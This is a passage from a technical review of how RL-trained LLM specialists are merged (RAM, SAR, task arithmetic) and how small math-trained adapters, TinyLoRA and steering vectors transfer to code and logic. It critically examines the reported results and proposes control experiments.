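λ = 1 + 0.1 × min(ρ, 2)

where ρ is the number of weights the specialist changed along with others, divided by the number it changed alone. The formula assumes that averaging removes 10% of what the shared weights contribute and that the unique weights have to make up for it. It also assumes that all changed weights contribute equally on average.

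Suppose specialist A changes four weights by (6, 4, 0, 0) and specialist B changes them by (0, 2, 3, 0). Each specialist changes one weight that the other doesn't and one weight that both change, so ρ = 1 and λ = 1.1.

| Merge | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Plain sum | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| RAM | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| RAM+ | 6.6 | 3 | 3.3 | 0 |

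If the specialists' shared change lay exactly on the weights that both had altered, RAM would give s + a + b in the earlier notation, with each part at full strength. But two unrelated changes can fall on the same weight, and RAM then halves both.

Yuan and colleagues tested RAM on three public agents trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct: CURE for coding, ToolRL for tool use and MemAgent for answering questions about long documents. Training had changed 3.2% of the coding agent's weights, 46.2% of the tool-use agent's and 54.3% of the memory agent's. The scores below are averages of four tests per domain.

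| Model | Coding | Tool use | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 32.3 | 55.2 | 58.6 |
| Coding agent | 40.7 | 52.3 | 55.0 |
| Tool-use agent | 35.5 | 73.6 | 53.3 |
| Memory agent | 40.8 | 53.6 | 78.9 |
| Task arithmetic | 42.1 | 61.6 | 71.1 |
| DARE with task arithmetic | 41.2 | 73.6 | 75.2 |
| RAM | 41.9 | 76.4 | 76.2 |
| RAM+ | 42.8 | 77.1 | 79.7 |

RAM+ beat every specialist in that specialist's own domain, but some of the margins are fragile. Its largest lead over the tool-use agent, 70.8% to 58.3%, is a difference of three tasks, since the percentages imply that the test has only 24. The amplification factor of 0.1 also had the best average on these benchmarks of the five values tried.

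The memory agent scored as well on coding as the coding agent did. Either training on long documents transfers well to code, or both runs fixed some general weakness in the starting checkpoint's answers. Either way, the agents' skills aren't neatly separate, so their successful merge isn't evidence that merging can combine separate skills.

The share of weights changed ranges from 3.2% to 54.3% across the coding, tool-use and memory agents, but this range may also be weak evidence of differences between the domains. Three groups trained the agents with different recipes. When Wang and colleagues trained their specialists with a single recipe, about 30% of the weights changed in each. Attributing the range to the domains would require training all three agents with one recipe.

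A "unique" weight, meaning one that only one agent changed, is not necessarily specific to that agent's domain. Of the weights the tool-use agent changed, 40.8% were unique, and for the memory agent the figure was 47.5%. If each agent had changed as many weights as it did but at random, the figures would be 44% and 52%. Only 6.3% of the coding agent's changed weights were unique, or about 0.2% of the whole model, so RAM averages nearly all of its changes.

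Yuan and colleagues tested the unique changes separately. Adding only one agent's unique changes to the starting checkpoint improved that agent's domain and did almost no harm in other domains, while cutting those changes to a third sharply reduced the gain. This supports the case against dilution. A matching test of the shared changes would be needed to tell whether they or the unique changes contribute more to the skill.

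Outside tests have been less favourable to RAM. Sun, Hou and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival method in *ResMerge*, merged two groups of three reasoning specialists. RAM averaged 32.7 in one group and 42.2 in the other, below task arithmetic's 38.7 and 45.5. RAM did better on math in both groups, but tool use pulled its averages below task arithmetic's. In the first group, RAM scored 1.2 on tool use, against 32.5 for task arithmetic and 45.6 for the starting checkpoint. One of that group's specialists scored only 2.3 on tool use. RAM keeps changes unique to one specialist at full strength, so it probably preserved the damage to that specialist's tool use along with its skill. On AppWorld, where both specialists came from the same recipe, McClendon found no detectable difference between RAM+ and TIES.

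### SAR: projecting the math delta before merging

RAM divides a delta by which weights changed. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Rewiring for Exploration, Purification, and Model Merging*, divide it by direction instead. They argue that reinforcement learning mostly reconnects abilities that the starting checkpoint already has, so the useful part of a delta should lie along the singular directions of the starting weights W₀. Their method, subspace-aligned rewiring (SAR), works on each matrix as follows:

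1. Find the top k output directions U and input directions V of W₀.
2. Reduce the delta to its own top k singular components, ΔWₖ.
3. Compute M = UᵀΔWₖV, a table of how strongly the delta connects each input direction to each output direction.
4. Replace the delta with UMVᵀ, which discards everything outside those directions.

With k = 1, the earlier delta with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) has a rank-1 component with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2). If the leading input and output directions of W₀ are both (1, 0), M is the single number 2, and the projected delta has rows (2, 0) and (0, 0). The projected delta keeps 4 of the delta's 20 units of squared length.

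Zhang and colleagues looked for the smallest k that preserved each trained model's math scores. For DeepScaleR, a public 1.5B math model, 1% of the directions was enough, and M had 0.58% as many entries as the model has weights. That ratio was 0.64% for a 32B model but 7.75% for a 4B model. A 7B model trained directly from pretrained weights needed 30% of the directions.

These sizes don't match the procedure as written. If k is 1% of a square matrix's width, M should have only 0.01% as many entries as the matrix. The reported size suggests that the experiments used far more than 1% of W₀'s directions. A projection onto random directions kept 58% of DeepScaleR's gain on AIME'24, which would also be surprising if it retained only 1% of the directions on each side. The number matters because the singular directions of a square matrix together span the whole space. If SAR used all of them, the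 projection would leave the delta of a square matrix unchanged, apart from the reduction in step 2.

Zhang and colleagues merge the two experts by projecting only the math expert's delta and adding it to the complete code expert. The scores are averages over repeated attempts.

| Model | 1.5B math | 1.5B code | 14B math | 14B code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 31.67 | 23.00 | 67.71 | 54.20 |
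| Math expert | 40.31 | 27.20 | 74.27 | 56.70 |
| Code expert | 39.48 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 61.00 |
| Task arithmetic | 36.25 | 31.80 | 71.04 | 54.60 |
| TIES | 42.08 | 31.40 | 73.54 | 63.30 |
| SAR | 43.44 | 32.25 | 74.38 | 63.40 |

Zhang and colleagues claim that the merged models surpass the best single-domain experts. All four SAR scores are higher, but the margins on math are small. The math test has 30 problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 960 answers. At 14B, the lead of 0.11 points is one more correct answer. At 1.5B, the lead is about 30 answers, equivalent to solving one more problem on all 32 attempts.

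To test whether the projection itself helps, they merged the 1.5B math delta after reducing its rank but without projecting it. The math score fell from 43.44 to 36.25, while the code score stayed at 32.25. This would be strong support, but the control's results look odd because both of its math figures (the average score and the share of problems solved at least once) are identical to those of task arithmetic, and its code score is identical to SAR's. That may be a coincidence or a copying error, so someone should repeat the control before relying on it.

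Zhang and colleagues also report that SAR improved six of seven agentic coding results for an unnamed in-house model, with an average gain of 2.5 points across all seven. These are the developers' own figures, and the test involved a single coding delta and no merging.

Zhang and colleagues describe the projected delta as a reasoning component that transfers across domains. But SAR chooses its directions from the starting weights and never compares the math delta with the code delta, so it can't identify what the two have in common. Their tests also suggest that the domains differ. Projection preserved the results of reinforcement learning on code less well when training started directly from the base model than when SFT had first taught the model the conventions of programming tasks. They conclude that the runs without SFT had learned things the starting weights did not yet contain.

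### What a successful merge can show

Merging can succeed under both accounts of reinforcement learning. If the specialists' changes are separate, they can add without interfering, and if the specialists share a change, merging can reinforce it. Even a merged model that beats both specialists fits either account, because the code delta may have strengthened the change the math delta made or added a different change that also helps with math.

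In the 1.5B merge by Zhang and colleagues, the code expert already had 90% of the math expert's gain on AIME'24, so the merge combined two models that were both good at math. Its success doesn't show whether both runs strengthened the same ability or made unrelated improvements. Small deltas also make merges harder to interpret, because they may merge well simply by not moving the model far. Parallel-RL, the method of Zhu, Jin and colleagues, gave similar gains whether they averaged the deltas or added them at full strength.

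A merge could distinguish the accounts if it left out the shared change. The simplest way of removing it doesn't work, though. Suppose two deltas of length 10 have a cosine of 0.06, all of it from a shared part s. Subtracting the code delta's component along the math delta gives

τ_code − 0.06 τ_math = 0.94s + b − 0.06a

and 94% of the shared part is still there. Averaging specialists from many domains would isolate s only slowly. The private part of each delta has a squared length of 94, compared with 6 for s, so even an average over 16 domains would be about half noise.

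If the shared change is concentrated in a few singular directions, fewer runs should be enough. One could train several seeds in each domain, set some of the runs aside, and use them to find directions that recur in every domain. Finding the directions in separate runs avoids picking out accidents of the deltas being merged. Each remaining delta then splits into a part along those directions and a remainder, which allows the following tests:

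| What to add to the starting checkpoint | If the gains come from a shared change | If the gains come from separate changes |
|---|---|---|
| Both remainders (a + b) | Most of both gains disappear | Both gains remain |
| The shared part alone (s) | Most of both gains remain | Little improves |
| Shared part once, plus remainders (s + a + b) | Both gains remain | Both gains remain |
| Shared part twice, plus remainders (2s + a + b) | Scores may rise further or overshoot | Little difference from adding it once |

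The first two rows distinguish between the accounts, and the last two test whether merging succeeds by reinforcing a shared change. Sun and colleagues cite an existing method that weakens shared directions after merging, because adding several deltas can make them too strong. The experiment would also need to remove random directions of equal total length, to check that any loss isn't caused merely by shortening the deltas. The format-only control described earlier would also help.

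Sun and colleagues have carried out a rough version of the first two tests. They took each specialist's rank-1 components, averaged them without the rest of the deltas, and then averaged the remainders without the rank-1 components. The rank-1 components were more similar between specialists on average, although this varied a lot between matrices, so removing them should take away part of any shared change. The average gains over the starting checkpoint on four math tests were:

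| Merge | Qwen2.5-7B group | Qwen3-4B group |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic on whole deltas | 15.6 | 14.9 |
| Average of rank-1 components | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Average of remainders | 10.2 | 17.4 |

Without the rank-1 components, merging still produced about two thirds of the math gain in one group and slightly more than the full gain in the other. The gains therefore didn't depend entirely on the leading directions, where the specialists were most alike. But what was left of the weight changes could also contain a shared part, spread over many weaker directions. The specialists had all trained on math or general reasoning, so the experiment can't show whether a math run and a code run would still merge well without what they share.

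## A small adapter trained on math, tested on coding and logic

Merging combines several deltas in one model, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributed. A more direct test is to add the delta from a single math run to the starting checkpoint and score the result on code and logic. A small adapter suits this test because a few hundred trained numbers can't hold many theorems or solution methods. If they raise math scores, they probably do so by changing how the model uses the knowledge it already has. Such a change could help with code and logic too, but it could also be a habit, such as finishing every answer, that raises scores on almost any test.

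### How small the trained change can be

Reinforcement learning seems to need far fewer trainable parameters than SFT. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B on math problems with reinforcement learning and found that LoRA adapters reached the same peak accuracy as training all the weights, even at rank 1, which is about 3 million parameters for this model.

They had expected this after estimating how much information the rewards carry. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong carries at most one bit. Training on 10,000 problems with 32 answers each therefore supplies at most 320,000 bits, or about one bit for every ten adapter parameters. SFT supplies information with every token, and a worked solution can have thousands of tokens.

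Other LoRA experiments also show that reinforcement learning doesn't need a large adapter. *Tina* (2025) used LoRA on the 1.5B checkpoint from which Zhu, Jin and colleagues trained their specialists. Its models averaged 48.2% to 50.6% on six reasoning tests, and nearly all of them beat comparable fully trained models. *Structure Over Scale* reports that enlarging the adapter by raising its rank past a threshold made GRPO training collapse at moderate batch sizes.

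In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) used distillation to measure how small an adapter could be. They took four pairs of base and RL-trained models and had each RL-trained model answer 100 randomly chosen math problems. They then trained a rank-32 adapter on the base model's attention matrices to reproduce the RL-trained model's token probabilities on those answers. The adapters had 0.27% to 0.49% as many parameters as the base models and matched the RL-trained models on MATH-500 and GSM8K.

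Distillation gives an adapter much more information than rewards do, because it provides the probabilities of the 64 most likely tokens at every position. The result shows that a small adapter can represent what the trained model does on math, but not that reinforcement learning could find such an adapter on its own.

Two other groups trained even fewer numbers with reinforcement learning itself. Vakada, Li and Ji (2026), in *Label-Free Steering*, trained only bias vectors, which add the same list of numbers to a layer's output whatever the input. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with 3,584 outputs each, which makes 100,352 trained numbers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went down to a single number with a method they call TinyLoRA. It changes each matrix W to

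W + UΣ(t₁P₁ + … + tₖPₖ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V hold the leading singular directions and values of W (two of each in the main experiments), and each P is a small random matrix. Only the t values are trainable, and several weight matrices can share them. If W has leading singular values of 4 and 2, and the only P has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), the change is t(4u₁v₂ᵀ + 2u₂v₁ᵀ). Training can then adjust only t, which sets how strongly each input direction (v₁ or v₂) connects to the other's output direction (u₂ or u₁).

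| Trained numbers | Method | Model | Math test | Start | Small change | Full training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | TinyLoRA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six | 40.3 | 50.1 | 55.2 |
| 196 | TinyLoRA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Average of six | 40.3 | 53.2 | 55.2 |
| 100,352 | Bias vectors | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 45.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
| 688,000 | Distilled adapter, rank 8 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 23.3 | 48.2 | 49.2 |
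| 8.7 million | Distilled adapter, rank 32 | Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH-500 | 23.3 | 49.5 | 49.2 |

Training 13 numbers with TinyLoRA achieved about two thirds of the gain from full training, and training 196 achieved 87%. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that differences in architecture or pretraining may be responsible.

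TinyLoRA trains only 13 numbers, but together they change every matrix it is applied to. The small number of parameters limits which deltas are possible, because the random tables fix 13 directions in the space of all weights before training starts, and training can only combine those. These directions are arbitrary and still work so well, which suggests that many different deltas improve math. The deltas from two runs with different random tables should have a small cosine, but the runs could still make similar gains.

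TinyLoRA's success also qualifies the claim by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues that reinforcement learning avoids the principal directions of the starting weights. TinyLoRA can change a matrix only along its leading singular directions, so some changes along them must be useful, even if unrestricted training mostly changes the weights in other directions.

### What so few numbers can change

Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already has the knowledge it needs and that training mainly changes its style, for example by making its answers longer. The scoring set-up also seems to matter. In the experiments that trained only on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started at 76% and reached 91% after training 13 numbers. In the experiments on harder problems, which used a different prompt, the same model started at 88.2% on GSM8K and reached 91.8%. The change in set-up made a 12-point difference to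 the starting score, equal to most of the 15-point gain in the GSM8K-only experiments. The gains on harder tests are harder to explain this way. On MATH-500, training 13 numbers raised the score from 64.6% to 74.6%, although the starting score comes from another group's paper.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) studied an even simpler intervention. They used reinforcement learning on math problems to train a single "steering vector", which is added to the model's internal state at one layer, like a bias vector. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. Its main effect was to make answers begin with the word "To". Putting "To" at the end of every prompt, without the vector, raised the base model's score by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. This one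 word could therefore account for more than a third of the gain from full training.

The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the favoured opening was "Step" and the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. In the Qwen model, a vector one layer earlier did better than the last-layer vector, so the opening word isn't the whole explanation. The earlier-layer vector also made words about the working more likely, such as "calculations" where the model would have written "solution", as well as the marks that begin comments in Python code. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) similarly found programming vocabulary among the tokens closest to its learned vectors. Math training may therefore make some models' writing more like code, which could affect their programming scores without any change in reasoning.

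Akgül and colleagues compared whole answers and found that the base and trained models' most likely tokens differed at only 1% to 4% of positions. The trained model's choice was almost always among the base model's top five, and the disagreements came mostly where the base model was uncertain. When the researchers replaced the base model's token with the trained model's at every disagreement, the corrected model matched the trained model's accuracy exactly. This match was guaranteed, because when both models always pick their most likely token, correcting every disagreement reproduces the trained model's answer word for word.

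A second, more informative experiment used the trained model's tokens only where the base model's uncertainty was above a threshold, which affected 1.2% to 8.3% of positions. This matched the trained model's performance in one pair, came close in another and substantially improved on the base model in the other two. A model is also uncertain at some points in a program or a logic puzzle, but the best choice at those points may depend on the subject. An adapter trained on math could learn to make good choices in an equation without improving how the model designs a loop.

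Part of the gain may also come from the model answering more consistently. Vakada and colleagues rewarded each answer that agreed with the majority of the model's own answers to the same problem, without using correct answers in training. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 45.9% on MATH-500 with single answers and 73.4% with a majority vote. After training, a single answer scored 76.7%, so voting alone would have provided about 90% of the gain. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, however, voting would have provided only about 40%.

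The bias vectors were trained on 500 MATH problems and also raised accuracy on 4,500 others from 46.3% to 70.9%, so they were not just fitted to the training problems. Vakada and colleagues also report gains on image and audio questions, but they trained new vectors for each of those tests. These gains show that the training method works in several domains, without showing whether a vector trained on math would work outside it.

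### Similar effects with a cosine of zero

Steering vectors are also a clear example of perpendicular changes with similar effects. Two vectors at different layers change entirely different parameters, so if we treat them as weight deltas, their support overlap and cosine are both zero. Yet Sinii and colleagues found that training a vector at any one of many layers gave similar math scores. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vectors from all layers before the last also shifted the model's final internal state in similar directions, with cosines of at least 0.75 between their average shifts.

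The researchers argue that vectors at different layers work through different mechanisms, so the vectors have similar effects but perhaps not for the same reason. They also trained new vectors at layers 14 and 15, forcing each to be perpendicular to the original vector at the same layer, and neither performed as well as the original. It may be easier to get the same result through another layer than through a perpendicular direction in the same layer. Comparing two specialist models by how they shift the final internal state could reveal a shared effect that the cosine between their weights doesn't show.

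### Direct tests on code and logic

Few experiments have tested a small math-trained adapter outside math. Akgül and colleagues scored their distilled adapters only on math, Thinking Machines ran reinforcement learning only on math, and Morris and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to other fields.

The closest direct test is the LoRA experiment by Zhu, Jin and colleagues, although its rank of 64 is large for this kind of work. Their math adapter gained less than a third as much on logic as the logic adapter did, and about a fifth as much on code as the code adapter did. Both gains were within the reported margins of error.

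*Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding* (2026) tested another kind of adapter, which learns from MATH problems which decoding strategy to use. A decoding strategy determines how the model picks each token from its predicted probabilities. The adapter remained competitive on CodeContests, a set of programming-contest problems. Better sampling can evidently produce a benefit that carries over from math to code, without any change to the model's reasoning.

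Training all the weights removes the adapter's limit on capacity, but math-only runs still don't transfer reliably. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion weights with GRPO on more than 50,000 math problems, repeating each configuration three times. Scores improved steadily on math tests from GSM8K to AIME'24. Gains were marginal on HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and on a broad science exam. The larger models got worse at zebra puzzles, where the solver works out from clues which person has which attributes.

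That decline counts against the idea of a single reasoning ability, because the larger models also learned math most efficiently. But the cause could be the format of the answers rather than the reasoning. After training on thousands of math problems, a model may give one final value when a puzzle asks for a full table. Counting the invalid answers would show how much of the decline this explains.

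Wang and colleagues' math specialist improved more clearly at code. Its starting checkpoint had already learned from code examples during SFT, so math training may have strengthened an approach the model already used for programming. The tests also differ, since contest problems leave more room for long reasoning than the short functions in HumanEval.

### A "reasoning vector" taken from math models

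Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, report broader transfer, but they used a full weight change and not a small adapter. They took two public models trained on GSM8K, one with SFT and one with GRPO, and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct:

new model = θ_Instruct + (θ_GRPO − θ_SFT)

Zbeeb and colleagues report that the 1.5B model gained 4.9 points on GSM8K, 4.3 on HumanEval and 12.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. These figures compare the new model, prompted to "Think step by step", with the original model without that prompt. They didn't test the original model with the prompt, so the effect of the vector alone is the fairer measure.

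| Test | 1.5B, start | With vector | With vector and prompt | 7B, start | With vector | With vector and prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (math) | 45.1 | 47.7 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 58.9 | 60.3 |
| HumanEval (code) | 54.9 | 57.1 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 80.5 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 51.2 | 51.7 | 54.3 | 71.3 | 74.5 | 75.0 |
| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

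The vector alone raised code scores by 0.5 to 3.2 points. HumanEval has 164 problems, so a gain of 2.2 to 2.5 points is about four more correct programs, and each score comes from a single run with random sampling. A vector made from code training also raised the GSM8K score by 2.1 points. A shared change would produce transfer in both directions, but these gains are too small to be strong evidence for one.

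The 1.5B model's large gain on BIG-Bench Hard may simply reflect more usable answers, though it looks like the best evidence for logic. The test used five tasks: logical deduction, ordering events, tracking objects as they change places, arithmetic and closing brackets. The first three are multiple choice, so guessing on those and failing the other two would score about 11%. The 1.5B model started at 6.7%. A score below guessing usually means that many answers were unusable, for instance because they named no option. The 7B model started at 27.3%, and the vector added only 0.9 points. Zbeeb and colleagues also noticed that answers became more structured and more consistently formatted.

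It is also unclear what the vector contains. If the GRPO run continued from the SFT model, the subtraction leaves only the reinforcement-learning change, and the description of the experiments can be read that way. But elsewhere the paper presents SFT and GRPO as two alternative ways of training from the same start. In that case,

θ_GRPO − θ_SFT = τ_GRPO − τ_SFT

SFT deltas are often ten or more times as long as those from reinforcement learning, so the vector would be mostly the SFT change with its sign flipped. Adding it would push the model away from the style of the SFT solutions, and subtracting it would do the opposite.

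This matters for the most striking result, a fall from 45.1% to 33.4% on GSM8K after subtracting the vector. Zbeeb and colleagues take the fall as evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability, but the SFT change, or any disturbance of that size, could instead have caused it. Subtracting a random vector of the same length in every layer, like the control Ilharco and colleagues used for image classifiers, would test whether any disturbance of that size lowers the score. Measuring how far each donor model had moved from the common base would help show whether the SFT change was responsible.

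### Better reasoning or more usable answers

A test score combines two things. Suppose a model gives a usable answer, meaning one that is complete and in the expected form, to a fraction f of the questions, and that a fraction c of the usable answers are right. Then

score = f × c

If math training raises f on a coding test from 0.80 to 0.95 while c stays at 0.50, the score rises from 40% to 47.5%. That 7.5-point gain is larger than most of the cross-domain gains described here, even though the model reasons no better about code than before.

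Zbeeb and colleagues report a GSM8K score of 55.3% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before any further training, while Morris and colleagues report 76% and 88.2%. Differences in prompts, scoring and output limits can evidently change a score by over 30 points even when the weights are the same.

Reporting f and c separately would help, but c can be misleading. Answers that run past the length limit tend to be on harder problems. When training makes the model finish those answers, the usable answers include more from hard problems, so c may fall even if the model reasons as well as before. It is safer to compare the two models on problems where both gave usable answers, and to raise the length limit until almost every answer finishes.

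Answer length needs different treatment because it may contribute to the improvement as well as confound the comparison. Thinking Machines observed that answers grew longer during training as the models began to backtrack and check their work. If a math adapter helps with code by making the model check its program, forcing both models to write equally long answers would hide that improvement. Testing them at several length limits would show whether the adapter helps at every length or only when the model can write more.

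Control runs can separate these explanations further. Each would start from the same checkpoint and use the same math problems as the math adapter:

| Control | What it imitates | If it helps code and logic as much as the math adapter |
|---|---|---|
| "Think step by step" prompt, no training | A cue to reason | The gain needs no training |
| Reward for format only | Finishing and formatting answers | The gain comes from usable answers |
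| Reward for length only | Writing more | The gain comes from extra tokens |
| Random reward | The training procedure | Correctness played no part in the gain |
| SFT on the model's own correct answers | The content of good solutions | The gain doesn't depend on learning from wrong answers |

The random-reward control is worth running because GRPO's cap on updates may affect likely and unlikely answers differently, which could make the weights drift in a consistent direction. Without the cap, the drift should have no consistent direction. If the advantage A is unrelated to the answer, and S is the answer's score function, the average of A × S is the average of A times the average of S, which is zero because advantages average zero.

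Training on a format-only reward stops changing the model once every answer has the right format, perhaps after a few dozen steps. The resulting weight change will probably be much smaller than the math adapter's. Scaling it up to match would make the comparison less fair, because the run had already learned all it could from its reward.

Akgül and colleagues report a partial result on math for SFT on correct answers. They trained adapters on a base model's stored answers, concentrating on the positions where the model had been uncertain. Training on correct answers alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's MATH-500 score from 29.8% to 39.8%, and training on wrong answers as well raised it to 50.2%. About half of the math gain therefore depended on the contrast with wrong answers, but they didn't test whether this half carries over to code or logic. The math SFT adapter of Zhu, Jin and colleagues lowered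 both code and logic scores, but it can't serve as this control because it was trained on a teacher model's solutions.

### Swapping adapters between domains

The full experiment would train one adapter each on math, code and logic from the same checkpoint, and test every adapter in all three domains. The adapters should have the same rank, training length and initial A matrix, with at least three seeds per domain. Swapping is then trivial, because each adapter fits the same frozen model. The gains fill a three-by-three table, which is easiest to read if each one is a percentage of the gain made by the adapter trained on the tested domain. The results of Zhu, Jin and colleagues give a first version:

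| Adapter trained on | Tested on math | Tested on code | Tested on logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 100% | 21% | 29% |
| Code | −11% | 100% | 43% |
| Logic | 50% | 39% | 100% |

One fully shared ability would put every entry near 100%, and separate skills would put the entries off the diagonal near zero. These lie in between, but the code column is especially uncertain because the code adapter itself gained only 2.8 points. The table also has no correction for format. If G stands for a gain on the coding test, the corrected figure for math is

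(G of math adapter − G of format adapter) / (G of code adapter − G of format adapter)

Suppose the math, code and format adapters gain 6, 10 and 4 points on the coding test. The uncorrected transfer is 6/10, or 60%. Subtracting the format gain from both the math and code gains lowers it to 2/6, or 33%. This correction assumes that the format gain is a separate part of the other two gains, which is only roughly true.

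The tests would have to be larger than most current ones. When two models disagree on a fraction d of n problems, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about √(d/n). If they disagree on 20% of the problems, detecting a 3-point difference at two standard errors takes about 900 problems. Variation between training seeds adds further uncertainty.

Even if the math adapter scores low when swapped in for code, it might contain the right directions for code but combine them in the wrong proportions. To test this, researchers could freeze the adapter's input and output directions and train only the small table of connections between them on code. If this works much better than the same training with random directions or the format adapter's directions, math and code share something that the plain swap didn't reveal.

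Vakada and colleagues provide a cheap way to predict the outcome. Let g be the gradient of the reward, and let P_S g be the part of it that lies within a restricted set of directions S. They show that a sufficiently small step of size η within S raises the expected reward by at least

(η/2) ‖P_S g‖²

The guaranteed improvement depends on how much of the gradient lies in S, not on how many parameters S has. In a test with nine sets of bias parameters, one per layer and all the same size, the sets that contained more of the gradient also trained better, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The same calculation could be done with S from the math adapter and the gradient g from coding problems. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, random directions of rank 16 would contain about 0.0015% of the gradient's squared length, so even a modest overlap would be well above chance.

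TinyLoRA could make the cosine between weight changes easier to interpret. If math, code and logic runs used the same random tables and trained only about 500 numbers, they would have far fewer ways to differ by accident than in ordinary training. The chance level for the cosine between two runs would be roughly 0.04, and the cosine between two seeds on the same domain should be much higher. A low cosine between math and code would then be better evidence of separate changes than it is when training billions of weights. The restriction could also force different skills into the same few directions, so interpreting each cosine would also require the scores of the swapped adapters.
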